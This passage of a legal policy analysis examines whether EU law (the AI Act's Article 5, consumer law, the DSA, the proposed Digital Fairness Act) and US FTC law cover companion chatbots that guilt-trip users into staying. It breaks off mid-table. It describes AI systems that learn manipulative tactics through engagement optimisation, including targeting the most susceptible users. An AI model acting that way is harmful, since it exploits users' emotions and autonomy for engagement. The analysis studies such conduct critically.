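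The guilt trip fits better under "purposefully manipulative". Nobody at the company in Cases 1 to 3 chose the tactic, but the Commission thinks the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, even though the phrase seems to require intent. The Commission includes techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better scores from the people who rate its answers, and the Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues on how systems learn to manipulate.

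Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A company could not easily call its guilt trips incidental if its app sends them because they work. It might have more success arguing that the word "purposefully" must limit what the ban covers, especially as the Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

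The Act can prohibit a technique even if it is not hidden. According to its preamble, the ban also protects people who know that something is influencing them but cannot control or resist it. This could cover open guilt trips, which Susser and colleagues do not count as manipulation.

Deceptive techniques undermine people's free choice by presenting false or misleading information that is meant to deceive them, or does. An app's claim to be lonely could qualify. Telling users that they are talking to a machine reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that some techniques may still work on users who have been told.

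### When does a technique distort a decision?

The technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed and autonomous choice. It only needs to be capable of this, so a regulator does not have to prove that it has already done so. The Commission borrows this approach from EU consumer law.

Regulators normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider particular individuals instead. This matters for engagement optimisation because a system can learn to manipulate only its most susceptible users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

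The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The chatbot is illegal if the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions, even though nobody intended the result.

It is harder to say whether guilt trips impair anyone's ability to decide. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longer after a manipulative farewell, but most of those who replied repeated that they were leaving, so they evidently still knew what they wanted to do. A company could therefore argue that the tactic delayed their decision without impairing it. A regulator could reply that people who act against their own stated decision are not choosing freely.

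### What is significant harm?

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act does not define "significant harm", so the European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort would not normally qualify.

The Commission notes that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and that even brief, reversible effects may be significant if they happen often. A regulator could therefore treat months of guilt trips as a single course of conduct instead of asking whether any one of them did serious harm.

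Significant harm is harder to establish by adding up small effects across many people. The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. On that view, taking ten minutes a day from each of a million people is not significant harm by itself.

Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and potentially leads to harms such as suicidal behaviour, which illustrates the kind of psychological harm the ban covers. The second has a human-like design and responds to users' emotions, which makes it more appealing and keeps them engaged. It is outside the ban as long as it does not also manipulate or deceive users in a way reasonably likely to cause serious harm, such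 as "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

Making an app engaging is therefore legal in itself. The examples leave it less clear whether dependence is a significant harm or only leads to one. The second example lists dependence alongside serious psychological harm, which suggests dependence may be enough, but the first mentions suicidal behaviour as well. The answer matters for an adult who has no diagnosable illness but finds it very hard to end a conversation.

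Because harm need only be reasonably likely, a regulator can act before anyone is injured. The main considerations are whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. A company is not responsible for harm caused by outside factors it could neither foresee nor control. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the company knows nothing about.

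### Children and other vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour. The system need not use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator also does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people in these groups may already find such decisions harder. But the distortion must still cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

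The Commission interprets the harm requirement more strictly for these groups, and recommends precaution when the evidence is uncertain. It gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions with children, fostering unhealthy attachment and manipulating how long they use it. This could increase their anxiety and dependence and hold back their social development. If the user in Case 1 were twelve years old, a regulator would have a much better chance of showing likely harm.

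Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The Commission explains that it is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so a person with long-standing depression might qualify. A companion app's most susceptible users may therefore have this protection if their difficulty is a lasting impairment, but not if it is ordinary loneliness.

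### The four cases under Article 5

The guilt trips in Case 1 are probably a manipulative technique, and they may distort the user's behaviour. But the user loses ten minutes a day and suffers no injury, so there is no significant harm and the Act's prohibition does not apply.

The app may still be illegal, because Article 5(1)(a) bans placing a harmful system on the market, and Cases 1 to 3 involve the same system. If its guilt trips were reasonably likely to make some users ill, a regulator could order the company to remove the guilt trips for everyone, including users who would never have become ill. Edwards makes a similar argument for banning harmless trespass.

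Whether harm is "reasonably likely" may depend on whether regulators look at each user separately or at all users together. If, as in the earlier calculation, the tactic raises the rate of depression from 2% to 2.2%, the chance that it makes any particular user depressed is only 1 in 500, but among a million users it would cause 2,000 extra cases. The Act refers to harm to "that person, another person or group of persons", and the well-being chatbot is illegal if it endangers "certain users". Both phrases suggest that regulators should look at all users together.

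In Case 2, the user clearly takes a decision by buying a subscription, but the price of an ordinary subscription is unlikely to be a significant financial harm. The harm might be significant if the app persuaded someone to spend their savings. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it is a more natural basis for a complaint.

Case 3 is the arguable one, because depression is a significant harm and it followed months of a tactic that the Commission would probably consider manipulative. The regulator would only need to show that the guilt trips were reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whereas a user suing for negligence would have to prove that the app caused their depression. The company would reply that research has not established that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, and that people become depressed for many other reasons. Internal tests showing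 that heavy users withdrew from their friends, or evidence that the company never checked, would help the regulator answer both points.

In Case 4 the harm is obvious, but there may be no prohibited technique. The Commission thinks a system that gives false information by accident may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the company has warned users about errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health. The company in Case 4 might not meet those conditions, since its app answers questions about medicines. Still, an isolated mistake about a dose looks more like a defect than a technique. Because Article 5(1)(a) requires both a prohibited technique and harm, it can fail to cover a poisoning as well as a harmless manipulation.

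### How the harm requirement changed

Harm has been a condition of the ban since the Commission's 2021 proposal, which Cohen describes. Bermúdez and colleagues quote the version that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted in late 2022.

| Version | Techniques | Intended or not | Harm, caused or likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Subliminal | Distortion must be the aim | Physical or psychological |
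| Council version, 2022 | Subliminal | Aim or effect | Physical or psychological |
| Final Act, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Aim or effect | Significant harm, including financial harm |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, the protection of groups and economic harm to the proposal. The final Act therefore covers more kinds of harm than the 2021 proposal did, but it requires the harm to be significant. On its face, the 2021 wording would have covered even mild psychological harm.

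### Is the ban too narrow?

Much of the criticism concerned these drafts, and the final text addresses part of it. Bermúdez and colleagues argued in 2023 that "subliminal", in its usual scientific sense, covers only stimuli that people do not notice. That definition would include an example from briefings on the proposal, in which an inaudible sound keeps a truck driver on the road longer than is safe. It would exclude advertisements tailored to someone's personality, because people notice the advertisement, even though they do not know why they are seeing that version.

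They proposed extending the term "subliminal techniques" to any technique that is likely to leave people unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works or what it does to their thinking. Under this definition, a system could be using subliminal techniques if its developers ran repeated A/B tests to find the most influential message, which is close to how engagement optimisation works. Huawei funded the research, yet the definition is broader than one might expect a technology company to prefer. The Commission's later reading of "subliminal" closely resembles this definition.

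*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, also argued that the draft left out the methods that matter most. A recommender system can change what people want as well as respond to it. It learns from their behaviour, influences what they do next, and then learns from the result. The article recommended covering techniques that are not subliminal, and the final Act does so. It also recommended requiring informed consent for experiments that materially alter people's behaviour, but Article 5 does not include this requirement.

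The article also proposed treating lost time and lost autonomy as harms. If lost time counted, the ban could cover Case 1, provided the user would otherwise have spent the time better. Counting lost autonomy would widen the ban much more, because every successful manipulation would then cause harm, and only the requirement that the harm be "significant" would keep the ban from covering all of them.

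Cohen objects that the draft treated some groups as vulnerable and everyone else as rational. Machine learning can find weaknesses specific to one person, adjust its approach as that person responds, and keep trying indefinitely. A list of vulnerable groups cannot cover these weaknesses. The Commission now says that exploiting other vulnerabilities can breach Article 5(1)(a), which partly answers the objection. But a lonely adult still has less protection than a child, because in the adult's case the regulator must prove a prohibited technique and an impaired ability to decide.

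### The case for requiring harm

Defenders of the harm requirement can argue that it leaves room for ordinary advertising. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. That aim is sensible, but the harm requirement is only part of what achieves it, because an advertisement that uses no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique falls outside the ban on manipulation however much harm it does. The requirement matters for advertisements that are slightly manipulative, and there are probably many of those.

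The harm requirement also allows some manipulation that most people would welcome. The Commission mentions a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and fake phishing messages that teach employees to recognise real ones. A ban on these techniques regardless of harm would need separate exceptions for such uses.

Companies also want certainty about what is legal. Bermúdez and colleagues report industry's concern that a broad interpretation of the ban would be costly and discourage innovation. But requiring significant harm adds little certainty. The Commission says regulators must assess significance case by case and psychological harm is difficult to measure. A company can check in an afternoon how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye, but it may need months to find out whether those responses make people ill.

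The better argument for requiring harm is that penalties should be proportionate. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, which would be excessive for a guilt trip that wasted ten minutes of someone's time. The definitions of manipulation are also broad enough to include much minor influence. Bermúdez and colleagues defend their own broad definition by pointing out that companies may still use subliminal techniques that do not distort behaviour in harmful ways. Without the harm requirement, legislators would probably have to define the techniques much more narrowly.

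### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged in substance. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

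The new bans do not require significant harm. Making a fake image of someone without their consent is enough, even if nobody shows that it damaged the person's career or health. Several older parts of Article 5 do not require harm either. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, whether or not anyone suffers as a result. So legislators chose to require harm for manipulation, although it is not a general condition for banning an AI practice.

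A regulator can recognise a prohibited image by looking at it, but people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Still, the amendment offers a model for a narrower rule about chatbots. A company breaks the new bans if its system's design makes the prohibited images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could apply the same test to companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving. A regulator could test an app by saying goodbye to it two hundred times and counting the guilt-inducing replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

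### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a companion app and a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion.

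National regulators, known as market surveillance authorities, enforce most of the Act. The 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office would probably oversee Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, while a national regulator would usually oversee an independent companion app built on another company's model.

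The AI Office can order a company to explain its systems and to keep relevant data and documents, which for an engagement-optimised chatbot could include the reward signal and A/B test results. The Office can also make a company's promises to change its product legally binding. Anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator. But the AI Office's fines go into the EU budget, so a user who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

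Fines for prohibited practices have been possible since 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of a fine for manipulation under Article 5. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered incidents at AI laboratories. As far as public reports show, no regulator has yet had to decide whether months of guilt trips can amount to significant harm.

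## How does European consumer and platform law ban manipulation without proof of injury?

European consumer law has banned some manipulation since 2005, whether or not it injures anyone. A regulator has to show that a business distorted a consumer's decision, or was likely to, but not that the consumer ended up worse off. The AI Act takes its idea of material distortion from this law but also requires significant harm.

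### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The 2005 law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers how businesses promote, sell and supply products to consumers. The European Commission (2026) calls the directive a general safety net in its proposal to replace it with a *Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission points out that the directive applies to traders outside the EU if they target consumers in the EU, so it can cover a companion app run from California.

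Under the directive's general clause, a commercial practice is unfair if it both falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is roughly the care and honesty that consumers can expect from a business in that trade. Material distortion, as under the AI Act, means impairing people's judgement so much that they make a different decision, which here must be a "transactional decision", such as a purchase.

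The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices, and a regulator who proves either does not also have to prove a lack of diligence. A practice can mislead people through false information, through a deceptive presentation of true information, or by leaving out something they need to know. An aggressive practice significantly impairs people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which here means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on them. Either kind must be likely to change a transactional decision, but it does not have to cause injury or financial loss, and the trader does not have to intend the result.

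Finally, the directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator only has to show that the trader used one. One banned practice is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. The ban applies even if the claim is true and the product is good value. The ban would not cover a companion app that says it will be lonely, since the app has no livelihood. But an app that said it would be deleted unless the user subscribed would be using much the same guilt tactic.

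Case 2, in which guilt trips lead the user to buy a subscription, fits the directive well. Buying is a transactional decision, and the directive bars traders from misleading people about the motives for a commercial practice. An app that says it is lonely misrepresents why the company wants the user to stay. The company could reply that the average consumer, whom the law presumes to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, knows that software does not get lonely. That reply would be harder to defend if the company's own A/B tests showed that the messages sold subscriptions.

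The average consumer is a poor benchmark for a system that manipulates only its most susceptible users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. The directive allows regulators to judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group, but only if the group is clearly identifiable and the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. A company might say that it did not know which of its users were susceptible, but a regulator could answer that the company's own model had identified them.

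Harm becomes relevant again when a user wants compensation. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including damages, a price reduction or the end of the contract. To recover damages for depression, the user in Case 3 would still have to prove that the app caused it, though a regulator would not need that proof to stop the guilt trips.

### Interfaces that manipulate

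It is less clear that the directive covers Case 1, in which the user buys nothing. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, is not tied to purchases. It bans platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Those decisions could include whether to stop scrolling.

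But Article 25 does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. Since the directive covers most of what businesses do to influence consumers, Article 25 has a fairly small role. It might still apply to a platform that made it difficult to report illegal posts, for example, because reporting a post has little to do with buying anything.

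Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store users' content and make it available to the public, such as Instagram. An app that only offers private conversations with a chatbot probably isn't an online platform, though an app where users publish their own characters might be. So the DSA's ban on manipulation may not cover the companion app in the four cases.

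### Addictive design as a systemic risk

The Commission has pursued addictive design through a different part of the DSA. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the DSA. It thought that constantly rewarding users with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine it up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll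 breach the DSA*).

Preliminary findings are allegations that a company can answer before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (November 2026), a Chinese news report, still described the February findings as preliminary. The Commission was also investigating Snapchat's design at that point, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Harm matters in these proceedings only as a risk that the company should have managed. The Commission can rely on evidence that the company did not properly assess what infinite scroll might do, or did too little about it, without proving that the feature made a particular teenager ill. This duty suits tactics that nobody chose, because a company can breach it by failing to assess the risk. However, the duty applies only to the largest platforms, so it does not cover most companion apps.

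### Ten more minutes as a decision

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of new rules on digital markets. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council could still change it.

For Case 1, the most important provision may be Article 3(3), under which continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. The present directive defines such decisions mainly as decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice extended the term to decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Staying ten more minutes in an app that the user already has is less clearly covered. In its 2021 guidance on the directive,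 the Commission said that continuing to scroll through a feed counts, but the guidance does not bind courts. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats Article 3(3) as clarifying the existing law.

Consumer law has reason to protect a decision that costs the consumer nothing, because companies can earn money from people's time, especially if they sell advertising. Goutbeek, in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, calls OpenAI's January 2026 decision to introduce advertising on ChatGPT a turning point, because it gives chatbots the incentives that degraded social media. A user who stays to comfort a supposedly lonely chatbot may see more advertisements.

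The Commission's impact assessment also counts lost time as a loss to consumers. It estimates that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of that time. Eastmoney reports a separate estimate of €88.4 billion in financial losses avoided between 2025 and 2035. If those savings were spread evenly over ten years, time would account for a little over a third of the yearly benefit. Counting this time as a loss assumes that people would have spent it better elsewhere.

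Under Article 3(3), the user in Case 1 would have taken a decision the law protects, but a regulator would still have to show that the company influenced that decision unfairly. Keeping people talking would not in itself be illegal, so an app that people find hard to leave because it is funny would still be allowed under this rule.

The regulator in Case 1 could argue that the app's claim to be lonely misleads users about its motives and so makes them stay. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support this argument much better than a claim about illness, because they measured how long people stayed, not whether their health suffered. The company could reply that some people stayed only to object, which does not show that they were deceived. Testing the same message with and without the false claim would help settle this.

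### Who counts as vulnerable?

The proposal would also change the test for vulnerable consumers. The present directive refers to mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) traces this wording to the directive's existing rules on aggressive practices.

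Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, regardless of category. For companion apps, this improves on the AI Act, whose list of vulnerabilities leaves out loneliness. A recently widowed user might well qualify as vulnerable under Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, is less satisfied. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* argues that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can all change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Companies can infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour. The phrase "of such gravity" seems to exclude many of them. Someone who is tired and a little lonely at midnight may be easy to keep talking, but their circumstances would be hard to describe as grave.

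### Manipulative interfaces and the new blacklist

Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a company that offers only private chats.

It is unclear whether a regulator who proved manipulation would also have to prove that it was likely to change a decision. The ban mentions manipulation before distortion, so manipulation might be enough by itself, and Article 10 would then come close to banning process harm. But the word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation counts because it is one way of distorting behaviour. On either reading, an interface only has to be *likely* to manipulate people, so it is hard for a company to defend itself by saying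 the manipulation was unintended.

A company might also argue that the rule concerns interfaces, while a chatbot's reply is content. This argument would be weak for an app like Chai's, where choosing between replies was part of how the company designed and operated the product.

Regulators could avoid some of these questions by using the Act's new blacklist of ten deceptive designs. Eastmoney lists the ten from a leaked draft. Most concern shopping, such as hidden prices, false claims about stock, and subscriptions that are much harder to cancel than to start. But three of them resemble the tactics of companion apps:

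- repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- faking a notification that someone has contacted the user

Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that the published proposal still covers fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye is an attempt to make them reverse their decision to leave. A company might argue that one plea is not "repeated", but that argument is harder to make about a plea every night for months. It might also argue that the drafters had pop-ups in mind.

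Article 10(3) would let the Commission extend the digital part of the blacklist without new legislation, so it could add a specific entry for replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover offline practices as well. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects others to object that only the legislature should be able to ban practices in all circumstances. The power to update the list seems valuable for companion apps because training can replace one tactic with another faster than the EU can amend a regulation.

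The proposal also covers hidden influence by AI agents that can buy things for users. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract would have to disclose the payment and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had told it to buy things without asking. The rule would apply even if the sponsored product was the best one available. It resembles the fiduciary duties that Marks proposes for AI systems, but it would not cover an AI companion that only talks.

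### Can users switch off a relationship?

Until recently, "addictive design" was not a legal term in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) found no official definition. Two proposals from autumn 2026, the KIDS Act (which concerns children) and the Digital Fairness Act, were the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

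Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, if the company designed them to have that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. Domínguez de Olazábal gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions" as examples. According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep users interacting. The foreseeability test matters because no employee in Case 1 chose the guilt trips. Now that De Freitas and colleagues have published their audit, a company that tunes a companion for engagement would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such messages.

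Switching off autoplay is easy to understand, but a companion's simulated relationship is the product itself, so switching that off would leave the user with little reason to open the app. A more useful switch would stop the companion from pleading when the user says goodbye but leave the rest of its personality alone. Even this would take some work, because a company cannot delete a learned tactic as it would a separate piece of software, and another tactic may replace it, as Williams and colleagues found. The company would probably have to filter replies or retrain the model, and then check that the switch worked.

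EDRi's main objection is that the switch leaves too much to users. Its *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) had called for fairness by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of those who supported action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. Consultation respondents are not a representative sample, but a stronger reason to worry about the default is that most people never change one. Those who find an app hardest to leave may be among the least likely to look for a switch.

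Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made it hard for people to exercise a choice the law gave them, and people blamed the law. Article 29 of the proposal would partly address this by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. Hiding the switch would therefore be illegal, and a companion that begged its user not to use the switch would presumably break the rule too.

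The Commission has a reasonable case for keeping some features on by default. Many users of companion apps want warmth, and an app that was cold until they changed a setting would serve them badly. But few users would want an app to make them feel guilty for leaving. The law could allow warmth to be on by default and require messages that plead with users to stay to be off by default.

Companies might also use the switch as a defence, arguing that a user who could have turned off the guilt trips and didn't had accepted them. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaching any of the new digital rules would automatically be an unfair practice, but complying with Article 17 would not necessarily make a practice fair. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make this clear, which would be an easy amendment.

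### Is "addictive" the right word?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to Article 17 because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and, it says, no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction (ITIF, 2026). It argues that the Commission has confused addiction with attention, and that a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also apply to books and television.

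The clinical point is largely right. Even *Why Can't We Put Our Phones Down?*, by SOMI, a Dutch foundation that brings mass claims, accepts that "problematic use" describes addiction-like behaviour rather than a medical diagnosis. Article 17 would be very hard to enforce if it required proof of addiction.

But it doesn't require a diagnosis, and consumer law has never needed one. A shop that attracts customers with a misleading offer acts unfairly even if none of them is ill. ITIF's complaint about "excessive" use is more serious, because use can only be excessive compared with something. The user's own intention is a better standard than hours per day, since a lonely person might happily talk to an AI companion all evening. Someone who says goodbye and then stays because of the reply has used the app for longer than they meant to, and transcripts can show this without anyone defining addiction.

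This standard also helps with the comparison to books. A reader who stays up to finish a novel has usually changed their mind about going to sleep, without being lied to. A television cliffhanger is a closer comparison because it works rather like the "one more thing" tactic that kept people longest in the experiments. Article 17 might cover some cliffhangers followed by autoplay, but the only consequence would be that viewers could turn autoplay off.

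The objections from EDRi and ITIF therefore conflict. An off switch is a weak remedy, as EDRi complains, but it also needs less evidence to justify it. The Commission would need much better evidence of harm than it has now to ban simulated relationships outright, but the fact that many people want to spend less time on their apps may be enough to justify letting adults turn such relationships off.

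### Fines and prospects

A separate proposed reform of consumer enforcement would allow the Commission to investigate large cross-border breaches itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. National authorities acting in cross-border cases could impose smaller fines. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the maximum for these fines must be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned.

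The top rate is close to the AI Act's 7%, although a regulator would not have to show significant harm. This weakens the argument that such large fines are proportionate only when manipulation causes significant harm. The Commission evidently thinks a high maximum fine is compatible with a ban on distorting decisions, presumably because a regulator can impose small fines for minor breaches.

Some critics doubt that the EU needs the new Act. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes an argument that existing consumer, platform and data protection laws already cover many of these practices. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that deceptive design is often illegal already, but says this has not stopped it, partly because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex assessments. Kitson's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026) reports that the EU's consumer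 protection commissioner has cited data showing that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns. If that figure is roughly right, the general clause has not deterred many companies, and a blacklist that regulators can apply quickly might work better.

The German government accepts the need for reform but would rather amend the existing directive. Eastmoney reports that in October the government called the case for replacing the directive with a regulation insufficiently proven. The Commission wants a regulation partly because it can only enforce rules that apply directly, and a directive takes effect through 27 national laws. Even if Parliament and the Council agree, the new rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act entered into force. Until then, a regulator who wanted to act on Case 1 would have to persuade a court that the 2005 directive already protects a decision to log off.

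## How do American consumer protection agencies treat manipulation?

American federal law has no general ban on manipulating consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC has a separate test for each. A practice can be deceptive even if nobody loses money or falls ill, but it is unfair only if it causes substantial injury or is likely to. Section 5 therefore does not ban manipulation that neither misleads consumers nor causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury.

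### When is a practice deceptive?

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) calls a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect what people do or decide about a product or service. The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually misled anyone.

Under the statement, people have been injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". Someone misled into buying a product counts as injured even if the product turns out to be good value. This is very close to the European idea of material distortion, and is probably the closest Section 5 comes to recognising process harm.

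Hiding the purpose of a message can also be deceptive. The FTC has acted against companies whose sales representatives misrepresented why they were contacting customers. The FTC (2016) also applied the deception test to ads whose format hides that they are ads. A message from a companion app saying it is lonely hides the message's purpose in much the same way.

As under EU consumer law, the company's best defence is that no reasonable person believes software gets lonely. The FTC does not hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding. In its example, a baker can sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even though a few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group. It notes that terminally ill people, for instance, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated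 claims about cures. People who download a companion app because they are lonely may be similarly inclined to believe that it cares about them, so a standard disclaimer that the characters are not real might not protect the company.

### When is a practice unfair?

The FTC set out its unfairness test in 1980, and Congress later wrote a version of it into the FTC Act. Under the test, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

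A substantial injury usually involves money, or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. But a small harm can be substantial if it affects many people, so taking ten minutes a day from each of a million users could qualify, provided that time was a loss to them. The European Commission reads the AI Act more strictly, requiring a significant effect on each individual.

Before 1980, the FTC also asked whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". But it said that it had never relied on this criterion alone and would not do so in future, because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. It also thought that focusing on injury was the best way to ensure it acted responsibly. If manipulation can wrong people without harming them, as Ripstein's argument about the nap suggests, the FTC gave up the one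 criterion that would have covered it.

Conversely, a practice can be unfair without any manipulation. Opponents of an FTC rule on consumer credit argued that the agency could intervene only if a seller had used deceit or coercion or hidden important information. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, rejected that argument and upheld the rule, which restricted harsh terms, such as those letting a lender collect a borrower's wages without going to court.

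### Could the consumer have avoided it?

Manipulation matters to the unfairness test mainly because it can make an injury hard to avoid. The FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by choosing something else, but it intervenes when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

The 1980 statement describes a company whose workers took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. It also describes a dance studio whose teams of salesmen put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room until they signed a contract. Neither tactic was hidden, so open pressure can also make an injury unavoidable. The dance studio's tactic resembles that of a companion app that sends pleading messages when users say goodbye, except that the user can close the app.

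Covert influence raises a different problem, because people cannot guard against a danger they have no reason to expect. Suppose a companion app gradually makes some of its users dependent. They do not know why the app sends its messages, and they have not seen the company's data on what happens to its heaviest users. The company could reply that they were free to leave, which is a good answer for someone who stays ten minutes too long on the first night, but much less convincing if the harm builds up over months and the user notices only when leaving has become difficult.

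However, covertness only helps to show that people could not avoid an injury. The FTC must still prove that an injury occurred or was likely. The 1980 statement also says that, because "undue influence" in advertising and promotion is hard to define, the FTC acts only against practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury.

### The four cases under Section 5

| Case | Deception | Unfairness |
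|---|---|---|
| 1. User stays ten minutes longer | Arguable, because the claim to be lonely is false and may make users stay | Weak, because lost time may not be a substantial injury |
| 2. User buys a subscription | Strong, because a false claim leads to a purchase | Possible, if many users paid for something they did not want |
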